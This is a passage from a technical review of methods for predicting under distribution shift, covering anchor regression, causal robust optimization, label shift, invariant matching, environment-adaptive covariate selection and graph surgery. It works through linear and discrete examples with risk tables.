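Training data give only a lower bound on B, the length of β_seen, so the analyst has to choose B from background knowledge. The choice also depends on units. Converting X2 from metres to centimetres, for example, makes its coefficient 100 times smaller, so a single bound on the length of β makes sense only after the covariates are put on comparable scales.

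In the example, if a lies between −C and C, the best coefficient of X2 is (0.5 − gC)/(1 + g), or 0 if this is negative. The next table varies C for a weak shift and a strong one.

| C | Coefficient, g = 0.2 | Guaranteed risk, g = 0.2 | Coefficient, g = 9 | Guaranteed risk, g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 | 9.75 |
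| 2 | 0.08 | 1.54 | 0 | 36.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.55 | 0 | 81.75 |

For strong shifts, the choice of C hardly affects the predictor, which ignores X2 for any C above about 0.06, but it strongly affects the guaranteed risk, which grows with C². An analyst who is unsure of the bound C can therefore trust the recommended coefficients much more than the guaranteed risk. For weak shifts, both the coefficients and the guaranteed risk depend on C.

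### Simulations and single-cell data

To apply the method, an analyst first estimates the seen directions from the differences between the environments' means and covariances. The analyst then estimates β_seen. Kostin and colleagues do this by running anchor regression or DRIG with a very large γ and keeping only the part of the estimate in the seen directions. Finally, the analyst minimizes the three-term formula. If the analyst doesn't know where new shifts may occur, R can cover every unseen direction.

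The simulations used 15 covariates, one unshifted environment and six environments with random mean shifts, so training covered six of the 15 dimensions. The test shifts combined strong shifts in seen directions (γ = 40) with shifts of strength 0 to 2 in two new directions. For the new directions, Kostin and colleagues chose the least favourable true coefficients, which pointed opposite to the confounding term in the OLS fit. Every method's error grew linearly with the strength of the new shifts, but much faster for OLS and anchor regression than for the robust predictor, whose error was close to the theoretical lower bound. Since the true model was close to the one the method guards against, and the method was given the correct g, these simulations confirm the formulas but don't show how often the precaution helps.

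The experiment on real data is more informative about such shifts. It used measurements of gene activity in single human cells, some untreated and some with one gene suppressed. Kostin and colleagues selected 28 genes that were active in all untreated cells and predicted each gene's activity from the three genes most strongly related to it. For each of the 28 genes, they built three training sets, each with 10,691 untreated cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed.

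The test sets mixed new cells with the same suppressed gene and cells in which one of the other two predictor genes was suppressed. The second group made up 0, 33, 67 or 100% of the test cells. Kostin and colleagues varied the strength of the shift by keeping only the cells in which the suppressed gene's activity was closest to its average in untreated cells, from the nearest 10% to the nearest 90%.

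When all test cells had the same suppressed gene as in training, anchor regression and DRIG had the smallest errors. Once a third of the test cells had a different suppressed gene, both did worse than OLS, and the robust predictor did better than all three. Its advantage grew with the share of such cells. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the other invariance-based methods, including the earlier invariant causal prediction of Peters and colleagues, rose considerably.

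The result is notable because gene activity may not follow a linear model with additive shifts. But Kostin and colleagues used a shift strength of 50 for anchor regression, DRIG and the robust predictor, and smaller values might have helped anchor regression and DRIG against new shifts. They also fixed C at 1 in all 28 problems. In the two-covariate example, a strength of 50 would remove X2 for any C above 0.01, so the choice of C probably mattered little. The experiment mostly tested whether it helps to ignore directions that training did not cover, and it did help.

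### Bounding the risk from a causal diagram

Jalaldoust and colleagues study the same problem for discrete variables and classifiers. They use a causal diagram that shows which variables affect which, where hidden common causes may exist, and which mechanisms may differ between each training domain and the target. The analyst sets no bound on the size of the shifts, so a mechanism that may differ can change in any way. The method needs no counterpart of the bound B, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

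Partial transportability is the task of finding the largest error that a given classifier can have in any target domain compatible with the diagram and the training data. For discrete variables, a finite description is enough for this search, even though hidden variables can take any form and so allow infinitely many models. A discrete variable with finitely many parent values can respond to them in only finitely many ways, so one hidden variable can determine the response.

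For example, suppose X and Y are binary, X affects Y, and the two share a hidden cause. Then Y can respond to X in four ways: always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. A hidden variable R_Y determines which response occurs, and another hidden variable R_X determines the value of X. Eight probabilities, one for each combination of R_X and R_Y, describe the whole domain, however complicated the true hidden cause is.

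The largest error is then found by optimizing over these probabilities under two kinds of constraint. Each training domain's probabilities must reproduce its observed distribution, and two domains that share the mechanism of a variable must give its hidden variable the same distribution. Theorem 1 of the paper proves that this bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound holds for all compatible models. In the binary case, the objective and the constraints are linear.

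In the paper's version of this case, the target shares the mechanism of Y with the first training domain and the mechanism of X with the second. A classifier that predicts the opposite of X errs in about 10% of cases in the first domain and 5% in the second, but the constraints allow a target in which it errs in 91%. In the first domain, Y is 0 in 77% of cases, and the data fit a model in which the hidden cause alone determines Y. In the second, X is 0 in 86% of cases. The hidden cause can therefore make X and Y equal in 91% of cases in the target, with both 0 in 77% and both 1 in 14%, and the classifier is wrong whenever they are equal.

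Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of only 0.18 for this classifier. They found it with a gradient-based search that uses neural networks to represent the unknown mechanisms, which makes the method usable for larger problems. The search gives a valid upper bound only if it reaches the global maximum, and here it appears to have stopped far below that maximum.

In the example with ten binary causes from the first section, the worst-case errors can be somewhat larger than the search found. The search put them at about 90% for the classifier that uses the causes and W, and at 5% for the one that reports Z. If W becomes the opposite of the hidden flip in the target, the first classifier is almost always wrong. If the ten causes are also almost always 0, Z is wrong in nearly 10% of cases. This is still below the 20% error of the classifier that uses only the causes, so reporting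 Z remains the best of the three.

### Causal robust optimization

A method that finds the hardest target for a given classifier can also improve the classifier. Jalaldoust and colleagues call their procedure causal robust optimization (CRO). It starts from a random classifier and repeats the following steps:

1. Find the compatible target domain in which the current classifier has the largest error.
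2. Draw data from this domain and add them to a growing collection of datasets.
3. Train a new classifier to minimize its largest error over the collection.

The procedure stops when the classifier's error on the hardest new domain is barely higher than its error on the domains already collected. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the resulting classifier has the smallest worst-case error over all compatible targets. The proof relies on finding the hardest domain at every step, so the doubts about the gradient-based search apply here too. In the example with ten causes, CRO produced a classifier that outputs Z.

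They also tested it on a standard image task, classifying whether a handwritten digit is at least five. The digits are coloured, and colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other. In the target domain, the relationship between colour and label may change in any way. Ordinary training had an estimated worst-case error of 0.95. Two methods designed for changing distributions had lower worst-case errors, 0.90 and 0.65, but still did worse than guessing.

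The first hard domain that CRO generated linked green to the label 1, so the next classifier learned to use that link. The second domain linked red to the label 1. Colour therefore did not help a classifier trained on both, and its worst-case error fell to about 0.25, the same as for a classifier trained on grey images. This comparison gives CRO an advantage, because only CRO had the diagram, which shows that the colour mechanism may change.

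### Replacing the diagram with a pretrained representation

It is rarely feasible to draw a causal diagram for the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, extended CRO to such data by assuming one simple diagram, in which a hidden variable U affects both the covariates X and a binary outcome Y, and X affects Y. Y depends on X and U in the same way everywhere, but the distribution of U, or its link with X, may change.

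Their example is a panel of people who answer moral questions. X is the question, Y the answer, and U the moral outlook of the person who chose to respond. The probability of a given answer is

P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) P(y | x, u).

The first factor, called abduction, gives the probable outlook of a person who responds to this question. The second, deduction, gives the answer such a person would choose. The training data determine the sum but not the two factors.

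Suppose half of the answers to some question are yes. Half of the respondents might belong to a type that always says yes and the rest to a type that always says no, or both types might say yes with probability 0.5. If 90% of respondents in a new population belong to the first type, the share of yes answers rises to 90% in the first case and stays at 50% in the second. The adversary in the new version of CRO searches over all pairs of factors (here, the shares of the types and each type's probability of saying yes) that reproduce the training predictions.

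To make this search feasible, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe each x by a vector of d numbers from a pretrained neural network. They assume that both factors are simple functions of linear combinations of these numbers. A linear operation called the representation transplant can then change what the vector implies about U without changing what it implies about Y for a given U. The operation exists only if d is at least (K + 2)r, where K is the number of training domains and r the number of types. With two training domains and the 27 moral outlooks of their example, d must be at least 108.

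Under these assumptions, CRO reaches the smallest worst-case risk over the plausible targets, given unlimited training data and a perfect search. Three further conditions deserve attention:

- X must take finitely many values.
- The types of U must be fine enough. If one type combines people who would answer differently, the mix of people within the type can change between populations, and the deduction factor then changes even though nobody's way of answering has.
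- Each transplanted vector must correspond to a covariate value that can actually occur in the other domain. An analyst can check this between training domains but has to assume it for the target, where even the covariates are unobserved.

In one version of the coloured digits, the link between colour and label reverses in the target. The new method was right in 76% of cases there, while six established methods fell to about 10%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe its results as competitive on two benchmarks of ordinary photographs and drawings, where the assumptions hold only approximately. The coloured digits fit the assumptions almost exactly, so the large gain there shows what the method can do under favourable conditions.

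Structural knowledge sometimes removes the ambiguity altogether. In *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025) give an example in which Y is the last digit of X1 − X2 plus noise in training, and X3 replaces X1 in the target. No set of covariates is invariant. But if there are no hidden confounders, an analyst who knows Y's parents in both domains and knows that the mechanism is the same can learn noisy subtraction from the training data and apply it to X3 and X2.

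### New values of an exogenous variable

The effect of a shift can be unpredictable even if its direction appeared in training. Let g again be the function through which an observed exogenous variable A moves the covariates, and suppose a test intervention sets A to a value that never occurred in training. Proposition 4.9 of Christiansen and colleagues shows that if nothing restricts g outside the training range of A, distribution generalization can be impossible even when the training data identify the causal function.

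The confounded example makes this concrete. Let X = g(A) + H + e_X and Y = X + H + e_Y, with Gaussian noises. In training, A varies between −1 and 1, where g(A) = A. The analyst knows that the causal slope is 1. Now an intervention sets A to 2 for everyone. The best guess of H is half of H + e_X, so the best predictor is

X + (X − g(2))/2,

with a risk of 1.5. If g continues as a straight line, g(2) is 2. But the training data are equally compatible with a curve for which g(2) is 5. An analyst who assumes 2 when the truth is 5 has a risk of 3.75, compared with 2 for the causal function.

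No function of X has a smaller worst-case excess risk than the causal function. To improve on the causal function, a predictor has to estimate g(2) from one observation of X, which equals g(2) plus noise of variance 2. By a classical result on estimating a Gaussian mean, the worst-case squared error of any such estimate is at least 2. The error in the prediction is half the error in the estimate, so the predictor's worst-case excess risk is at least a quarter of 2, or 0.5. The causal function attains this bound, since its excess risk is exactly 0.5 for every value of g(2). A sample of covariates from the new setting, even without outcomes, would make a better guarantee possible, because their average is an estimate of g(2).

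## Changes to the outcome or to its unmeasured causes

Most of the results so far assume that interventions do not change the equation for the outcome, but some interventions do. In the illness version of the chain example, where Y is severity, X1 an exposure and X2 a symptom, a new strain of the virus might make everyone sicker at the same level of exposure. The guarantee for predicting from the causal parents then no longer holds, and an effect of the outcome can become the better predictor.

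### Why the guarantee excludes the outcome

The causal function has constant risk only as long as the noise in Y stays the same. If an intervention adds an amount S to Y in the chain example, the error of the causal predictor X1 becomes e_Y + S and its risk becomes 1 + E[S²], which is unbounded if the shift is. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore state the minimax result for causal coefficients only for interventions on variables other than Y. The theorem for invariant sets doesn't apply either, because no set of covariates is invariant when the outcome's own mechanism varies, as Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) note in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*.

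A shift in an unmeasured cause of Y has the same effect, even though the equation for Y stays as it was. In the confounded example, X = H + e_X and Y = X + H + e_Y. Let an intervention add an independent shift with second moment at most D to H. The worst-case risk of slope b is

(2 − b)²(1 + D) + (1 − b)² + 1,

and the minimax slope is 2 − 1/(2 + D). For D = 8, this slope is 1.9 and its worst-case risk is also 1.9, compared with 3.5 for OLS and 10 for the causal slope of 1.

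Shifts in X move the minimax slope down from the OLS value of 1.5 towards 1, while shifts in H move it up towards 2. Raising H by one unit raises X by 1 and Y by 2, so the prediction error stays the same only if the slope is 2. If the unmeasured cause affected Y but not X, its shift would be indistinguishable from a shift in Y, and X would contain no information about it.

In a similar example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift a hidden confounder by increasing amounts. The causal coefficient has a larger error than OLS at every size of shift, so strong interventions alone are not a reason to prefer the causal coefficient.

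### Weighing a cause against an effect

Now let both Y and X2 shift in the chain example:

Y = X1 + e_Y + S_Y, X2 = Y + e_2 + S_2.

The second moment of S_Y is at most D and that of S_2 at most D2. The shifts are independent of X1 and the noises, and the average of their product is zero. The best predictors have weights that add up to 1, because any other total leaves part of X1 in the error. With weight w on X2 and 1 − w on X1, the error is

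(1 − w)(e_Y + S_Y) − w(e_2 + S_2),

so the worst-case risk is (1 − w)²(1 + D) + w²(1 + D2). It is smallest at

w = (1 + D)/(2 + D + D2),

where it equals (1 + D)(1 + D2)/(2 + D + D2).

| D (shift in Y) | D2 (shift in X2) | Minimax weight on X2 | Its worst-case risk | Same for OLS (weight 0.5) | Same for X1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 9 |
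| 0 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 0 | 98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 25 | 1 |

The symptom X2 is the reliable covariate when only Y shifts, because it moves with Y. When only X2 shifts, its weight is 1/(2 + D2), as found earlier, which approaches zero as D2 grows. If both shifts can be equally large, OLS is minimax, although its risk grows with the shifts.

If the shifts in Y and X2 are both unlimited, no linear predictor has a finite worst-case risk. A finite risk would require both w = 1, to cancel the shift in Y, and w = 0, to avoid the shift in X2. The same problem arises if Y has no measured effects, because the analyst then cannot detect that Y has shifted.

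### What the training data must show

An analyst who knows the chain equations needs only the two bounds to set the weight. An analyst who has only one Gaussian training distribution needs more, because the reversed chain, in which X2 causes Y and Y causes X1, fits equally well. For a shift in Y with D = 8, the minimax predictors of the two models are

0.1 X1 + 0.9 X2 (original chain) and 1.625 X1 + 0.125 X2 (reversed chain).

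In each model, the predictor puts most of its weight on the effect of Y. If the reversed chain is true, the predictor for the original chain has a worst-case risk of about 8.04, compared with a best possible value of 1.625.

A second, labelled training environment in which Y shifts would distinguish the original chain from the reversed one. In the original chain, the averages of Y and X2 rise by the same amount and the average of X1 does not change. In the reversed chain, the average of X1 rises half as much as that of Y, and the average of X2 does not change.

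Without labels, an analyst who sees that the average of X2 has risen while X1 is unchanged cannot tell whether Y shifted, which calls for more weight on X2, or X2 itself shifted, which calls for less.

The variation in the training data must also cover both kinds of shift if both can happen later. Suppose only Y shifted in training and the analyst chooses w = 0.9. If a later intervention shifts X2 with second moment 8 and leaves Y alone, the risk is 7.3, while predicting from X1 alone would give a risk of 1.

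### Anchors that act on the outcome or on hidden variables

Anchor regression can learn this weighting without information about which equation shifted, because its guarantee covers stronger versions of the shifts that the anchor A produced in training. These are shifts in the covariates alone if A enters only the covariates' equations, and shifts in Y or H if A enters the equation for Y or H instead.

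The following solutions are for γ = 8, an anchor that takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, and an effect of size 1 on a single variable.

| Example | Anchor acts on | Solution, γ = 8 | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of the causal function | Solution for very large γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X1 | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 |
| Chain | X2 | 0.9 X1 + 0.1 X2 | 0.9 | 1 | X1 |
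| Chain | Y | 0.1 X1 + 0.9 X2 | 0.9 | 9 | X2 |
| Confounded | X | 1.1 X | 1.9 | 2 | X |
| Confounded | H | 1.9 X | 1.9 | 10 | 2X |
| Confounded | Y | 1.5 X | 9.5 | 10 | 1.5 X |

In the last row, the anchor moves Y but not X, so no choice of slope can reduce the error the shift adds. More generally, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that a linear predictor has the same error distribution under every shift in the anchor's directions if and only if its training errors are uncorrelated with the anchor. Since A, X and Y are observed in training, an analyst can check whether such a predictor exists.

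An anchor that acts on Y or H is not a valid instrument, so the limit for large γ is no longer the causal function. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, describe this as a trade in which the analyst gives up causal inference but keeps the robustness.

The data in the confounded example also fit the earlier model with causal slope 2, in which H and e_X swap roles. If A acts on H, then A is a valid instrument in that model. Both models imply the same distribution of X and Y for any new value of A, so 1.9X is minimax for γ = 8 in both.

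A single anchor, however, provides information about only one direction of shift. If A moves Y and X2 by equal amounts in the chain example, the solution is 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 for every γ, because the two effects on the error cancel. This predictor is safe against shifts of any size in which Y and X2 receive equal amounts, but not against a large shift in only one of them. To learn about separate shifts, the analyst needs anchors that move Y and X2 separately.

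### Causal regularization with two environments

Berarducci and colleagues use two training environments to bound the second moments of the test distribution. Their method also allows changes to the outcome, because no part of Y's equation has to stay the same.

The method computes the difference between the two environments' second-moment matrices. Let G be the part of this difference for the covariates and Z the part for the products of the covariates with Y. The method then finds coefficients β* that solve Gβ* = Z. Its worst-case risk for coefficients b is the average training risk plus

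(γ/2)(b − β*)ᵀ|G|(b − β*),

where |G| is G with its negative eigenvalues made positive. The minimax coefficients move from pooled OLS at γ = 0 towards β* as γ grows.

Suppose the first environment is the unshifted chain example and the second adds a shift with second moment m to Y. The weight on X2 is (1 + D)/(2 + D), where D = m(1 + γ)/2. This matches the earlier formula with D2 = 0. For m = 2 and γ = 7, D is 8 and the weight is 0.9.

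Berarducci and colleagues simulate a harder case, in which X1 and Y share a hidden cause, X2 is an effect of Y, and the second environment shifts X1, X2 and Y together. The causal predictor is X1, but their method's estimated limit was 0.44 X1 − 0.92 X2. The weight on X2 is negative because Y lowers X2 in this model.

The limit equals the causal coefficients only under extra assumptions:

- The conditional mean of Y given its causal parents is linear and the same in every environment.
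- The average product of each covariate with the causal function's error is the same in every environment.
- G is invertible, so the environments differ in every direction of the covariate space.

The assumption about the conditional mean is weaker than the usual requirement that the whole conditional distribution stay the same, and on its own it would let the noise in Y become more variable. But in the chain example, the average product of X2 and the error e_Y equals the variance of e_Y, so the assumption about products rules out a change in that variance. When the covariates include effects of Y, the two assumptions together therefore allow fewer changes than the first does alone.

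The resulting class may not contain the shifts an analyst expects. Suppose one environment of the chain example shifts X2 with second moment 1 and the other shifts Y with second moment 2. Solving Gβ* = Z gives X2 a coefficient of 2, and the method's predictor approaches 2X2 − X1 for large γ. This predictor has risks of 9 and 7 in the two training environments, compared with 0.75 and 1 for the unshifted OLS fit. The difference between environments mixes two separate shifts. An analyst who expects stronger versions of both would want a weight on X2 between 0 and 1.

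Cross-validation may not detect this. The proposed procedure picks the γ with the smallest held-out value of the penalty, and the penalty is smallest at β*. With enough data, the procedure will therefore tend to choose a large γ regardless of how large future shifts are. In two simulations with a causal limit, it chose the largest value on the grid.

The experiments on real data don't test changes to the outcome. In the first, Berarducci and colleagues predicted one gene's activity from that of nine others in single human cells. They trained on 11,485 untreated cells and 1,120 cells in which an intervention had targeted one of four predictor genes, and tested on 417 other intervention environments. OLS had the smaller error in about 75% of them. When they trained on only 100 cells from each environment, OLS had the smaller error in 23%. They attribute this partly to OLS's greater sampling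 error in small samples.

The other experiment used a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal graph is known. The task was to identify which of 17 variables directly affect an infrared sensor. Among 857 pairs of environments for which cross-validation chose a positive γ, the method excluded 68% of the variables that are not direct causes, compared with 64% for OLS, but it found slightly fewer of the five direct causes than OLS did. None of the covariates is an effect of the sensor reading, so this experiment could not show how well the method uses effects of the outcome.

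### When only the outcome's frequency changes

A change to the outcome sometimes leaves all its effects on the covariates intact. For instance, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. Under this kind of change, called label shift, a single training distribution can be enough to identify the minimax predictor.

Let Y be 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for those without it, and let a symptom score X be normal with mean Y and variance 1. The loss is now 0–1, so the risk is the share of misclassified cases. An intervention may set the frequency of the disease to any value.

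A classifier has one error rate among the sick and another among the healthy, and its overall risk is their average, weighted by how common each group is. Its worst-case risk is therefore the larger of the two error rates. With a threshold of 0, both error rates are 0.16, so the risk is 0.16 however common the disease is. No other rule has a lower worst-case risk, because none has a lower risk when the two groups are equally common.

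If 90% of the training cases are sick, the rule with the smallest training error classifies a case as sick when X is above −1.10.

| Threshold | Error among the sick | Error among the healthy | Risk if 90% are sick | Risk if 10% are sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| −1.10 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The fitted rule misclassifies more than half of the healthy minority. Here too, though, it predicts better than the worst-case rule if the frequencies stay near their training values. If an analyst can limit the range of possible frequencies, the rule with the lowest worst-case risk is the one that is optimal for the permitted frequency closest to 50%. For example, if between 70% and 95% of future cases are sick, the threshold is −0.42 and the worst-case risk is 0.14.

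One training distribution identifies all these rules as long as it contains both sick and healthy people. It gives the distribution of X in each group, and by assumption neither changes. Every test distribution is a mixture of these two, so it is the same under all models that fit the training data. The groups' training frequencies don't matter with unlimited data, but in a finite sample the error rate of a rare group is harder to estimate. If a group is missing, the training data contain no information about its symptoms, and the rule is not identified.

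An analyst who has unlabelled test data can improve on the worst-case rule. If a share p of the test cases are sick, the average score is 2p − 1. An average of −0.4 therefore means that 30% are sick, and the analyst can use the best threshold for that frequency.

This argument requires X to contain only effects of Y. If X also includes a cause of Y, such as exposure, a change in the equation for Y generally changes the distribution of exposure among the sick, so reweighting the two training groups no longer gives the test distribution.

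### Learning a new outcome equation from unlabelled covariates

*Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) studies linear models in which the covariates include both causes and effects of Y. The coefficients in the equation for Y and the mean and variance of its noise may change in any way. The analyst has labelled data from several training environments and unlabelled covariates from the test environment. Du and Xiang require Y to have at least one observed effect, because otherwise the covariates would contain no information about the change.

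The chain example illustrates their idea. Let Y = aX1 + e_Y, where a may differ between environments, and keep X2 = Y + e_2. The best predictor is

0.5a X1 + 0.5 X2,

which the analyst cannot use directly because a is unknown at test time. But a regression of X2 on X1 has slope a, and it needs no outcomes. If F is the fitted value from this regression, the best predictor is 0.5F + 0.5 X2 in every environment. Du and Xiang call such a fixed relation an invariant matching property.

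If a was 1 in training and is 3 at test time, the adapted predictor still has a risk of 0.5. The OLS fit from training has a risk of 1.5, and the old causal function X1 has a risk of 5. The adapted predictor can also handle a fixed shift that affects every record equally, because the shift changes the intercept of the regression of X2 on X1.

The training data must contain at least two values of a. If a is always 1, the fitted value F equals X1, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which of the two the predictor should use. With two values, only F works in both environments. In *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (2023), the analyst learns the fixed relation from labelled training data and re-estimates F from unlabelled data in each environment.

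The relation no longer holds under some changes. For example, if the variance of e_Y changes, the best weight on X2 changes too, so 0.5F + 0.5 X2 is no longer optimal. For such cases, Du and Xiang instead use a relation for the mean of Y given its parents, which is F in the chain example.

A change in the equation for X2 can be worse. Suppose a stays at 1 but the exposure starts to affect the symptom directly, so that X2 = Y + 2X1 + e_2. The regression of X2 on X1 again has slope 3, as if a had risen to 3. If an analyst attributes this slope to a change in the equation for Y, the resulting predictor has a risk of 4.5, although the best predictor still has a risk of 0.5.

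### Proxies for unmeasured parents

Unlabelled covariates can also help when the equation for Y is stable but one of Y's parents is unmeasured. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, argue that unmeasured parents explain why predictors restricted to causal covariates often do worse than ordinary regression in practice. A covariate that does not cause Y may still be a useful proxy for the unmeasured parent.

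Their main example is

Y = C1 + C2 + e_Y, X = C1 − C2 + e_X,

where C1 is hidden and all the variables on the right are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The observed parent C2 alone gives the predictor C2. Adding the proxy X gives 1.5 C2 + 0.5 X. The risks of these two predictors, fitted to unshifted data, are as follows.

| Change at test time | Risk of C2 alone | Risk with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
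| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C1 rises by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Noise of variance 16 added to C2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 16 added to X | 2 | 5.5 |
| Noise of variance 16 added to C1 | 18 | 5.5 |

The proxy is harmful only when its own equation becomes much noisier. The trade-off is the same as in the chain example, with the proxy in place of the outcome's effect. For a shift in C1 with second moment at most D and one in X with second moment at most D2, the minimax coefficient of X is again (1 + D)/(2 + D + D2).

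Zuo and Wang don't look for one compromise coefficient. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), decides in each new environment whether to use the proxy:

1. Fit a separate predictor for each candidate set of covariates, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarize the covariates in each training environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations, and record each predictor's error there.
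3. Learn a rule that uses the summary to choose a predictor with a low error.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled covariates and apply the rule.

The method can be used without knowing which covariates are causes, but it can learn when to drop the proxy only if the proxy fails in some training environments. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it concerns the average risk over environments drawn from the same source as the training environments.

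For linear models with mean shifts and added noise, Zuo and Wang also prove when the covariates contain enough information to make the choice. Changes that affect the covariates' means and covariances in the same way must also have the same effect on the mean of Y and on its covariances with the covariates. The last two rows of the table violate this condition. Adding noise to C1 produces exactly the same distribution of C2 and X as adding noise to X, but the proxy helps in one case and hurts in the other. No method that uses only covariates from the new environment can choose correctly in both cases. The analyst would also need outcomes from that environment or outside knowledge about which change is plausible.

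In simulations without such ambiguous pairs, EACS generally had lower error than either fixed predictor. When Y was very noisy and there were few training environments or observations, EACS could do worse than always keeping the proxy.

Zuo and Wang also compared it with a more flexible "contextual" predictor, in which every coefficient can depend on the summary. The reference setting below had 20 training environments for each type of shift and 100 observations per environment.

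| Setting | Mean squared error of EACS | Same for the contextual predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| Eight irrelevant covariates added | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Training shifts half as strong as the strongest test shifts | 2.11 | 2.36 |
| No shifts in training | 2.42 | 3.45 |

The contextual predictor, which changes every coefficient, is better than EACS when training data cover the test shifts and there are few covariates to adapt. Otherwise it must estimate too many changes or extrapolate them, whereas EACS only chooses among predictors it has already fitted.

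Two applications gave more modest results. For hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., Zuo and Wang used four weather covariates and treated each of 730 days as an environment. For individual incomes in the 2018 American Community Survey, they treated the US states and Puerto Rico as environments. They tested only on days or states held out of training.

| Method | Mean squared error, bike rentals | Mean squared error, log income |
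|---|---|---|
| OLS | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | Not feasible |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

On the bike data, invariant causal prediction selected no covariates in any round of testing, so it always predicted the mean. Anchor regression selected γ = 1 every time, which makes it the same as OLS. EACS improved on OLS by about 4% and the contextual predictor by 13%, so adapting to the day mattered more than choosing covariates.

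The differences on the income data are small compared with the variation between groups of held-out states. In those results, both adaptive methods learned their summaries from the data. When Zuo and Wang used a fixed summary instead, EACS's error barely changed, at 0.6152, but the contextual predictor's error rose to 1.1792. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary lay far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for OLS.

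## Changes to known variables: graph surgery and the choice of a stable set

Sometimes an analyst knows which mechanisms may change, for instance because doctors prescribe a drug differently across hospitals. If the analyst can also draw the causal graph, it shows which parts of the training distribution will stay the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues based a method called graph surgery on this idea. The method starts from a list of mutable variables, whose equations may change in any way, and allows hidden confounders.

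### An unstable covariate that is still useful

Their main example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody recorded, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. The prescription policy differs between hospitals, so aspirin use is mutable.

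In a linear version, let Y be the severity of the cancer, A the aspirin dose, C the chest pain and H smoking:

Y = H + e_Y, A = wH + e_A, C = Y − A + e_C.

H and the noises are independent standard Gaussian variables. The policy w is 1 in training and may take any value later.

The dose contains information about smoking, and this information changes with w. Leaving A out doesn't solve the problem, because C depends on A. Of the four possible sets of covariates, only the empty set is invariant, and its predictor is the constant 0.

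Yet the effect of aspirin on pain is the same everywhere. Adding the dose back to the pain score gives A + C = Y + e_C, which is the pain the patient would have without aspirin. The relation between this sum and Y does not depend on w, and the best guess of Y from the sum is (2/3)(A + C), which is the surgery estimator for this example. It uses A to correct the pain score but not to infer smoking.

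| Policy w at test | OLS: 0.8 A + 0.6 C | C alone: C/3 | Empty set: 0 | Surgery: (2/3)(A + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.60 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 1.11 | 2 | 0.67 |
| −3 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3.12 | 16.67 | 2 | 0.67 |

Surgery has one third of the risk of the only invariant set, and its risk in training is just 0.07 above that of OLS.

### The steps of graph surgery

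The general method relies on the distribution of Y given some covariates Z when an intervention sets the mutable variables M, written P(Y | Z, do(M)). The intervention is hypothetical. For each patient, it sets M to the values that the analyst actually observed, so M stays available for prediction. But it cuts every influence on M, including those that differ between environments. The procedure is as follows:

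1. Draw the causal graph and mark the variables whose mechanisms may change.
2. Replace each hidden variable by links between the observed variables it affects. If the mechanism of a hidden variable may change, mark the observed variables it affects as mutable.
3. Choose a set Z of covariates that are not mutable and write down P(Y | Z, do(M)).
4. Test whether the training distribution determines this quantity. The ID algorithm, which other researchers had developed earlier, either returns a formula or proves that none exists without further assumptions.
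5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible Z. Also try versions in which the intervention sets Y as well.
6. Estimate each predictor that has a formula, and keep the one with the smallest error on held-out training data.

In the aspirin graph, the formula is

P(Y | C, do(A)) ∝ P(Y) P(C | Y, A).

Both factors on the right are the same in every hospital, and the analyst can estimate them from one training distribution with any standard method. The prescription policy does not appear in either factor.

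Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every predictor the search returns is stable, meaning that it does not depend on the mechanisms of the mutable variables. They also prove that if the search fails, no stable surgery estimator exists. Every predictor based on an invariant set can be written as a surgery estimator, but the aspirin graph shows that some surgery estimators cannot be written as predictors based on an invariant set. The search becomes slow with many covariates, because each additional one doubles the number of sets.

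### When the outcome itself is mutable

No set of covariates is invariant if the equation for Y may change, because conditioning can't block a direct influence of the environment on Y. This holds even if the covariates are all effects of Y, since P(Y | X) is proportional to P(Y) P(X | Y) by Bayes' rule, and P(Y) changes with the equation for Y.

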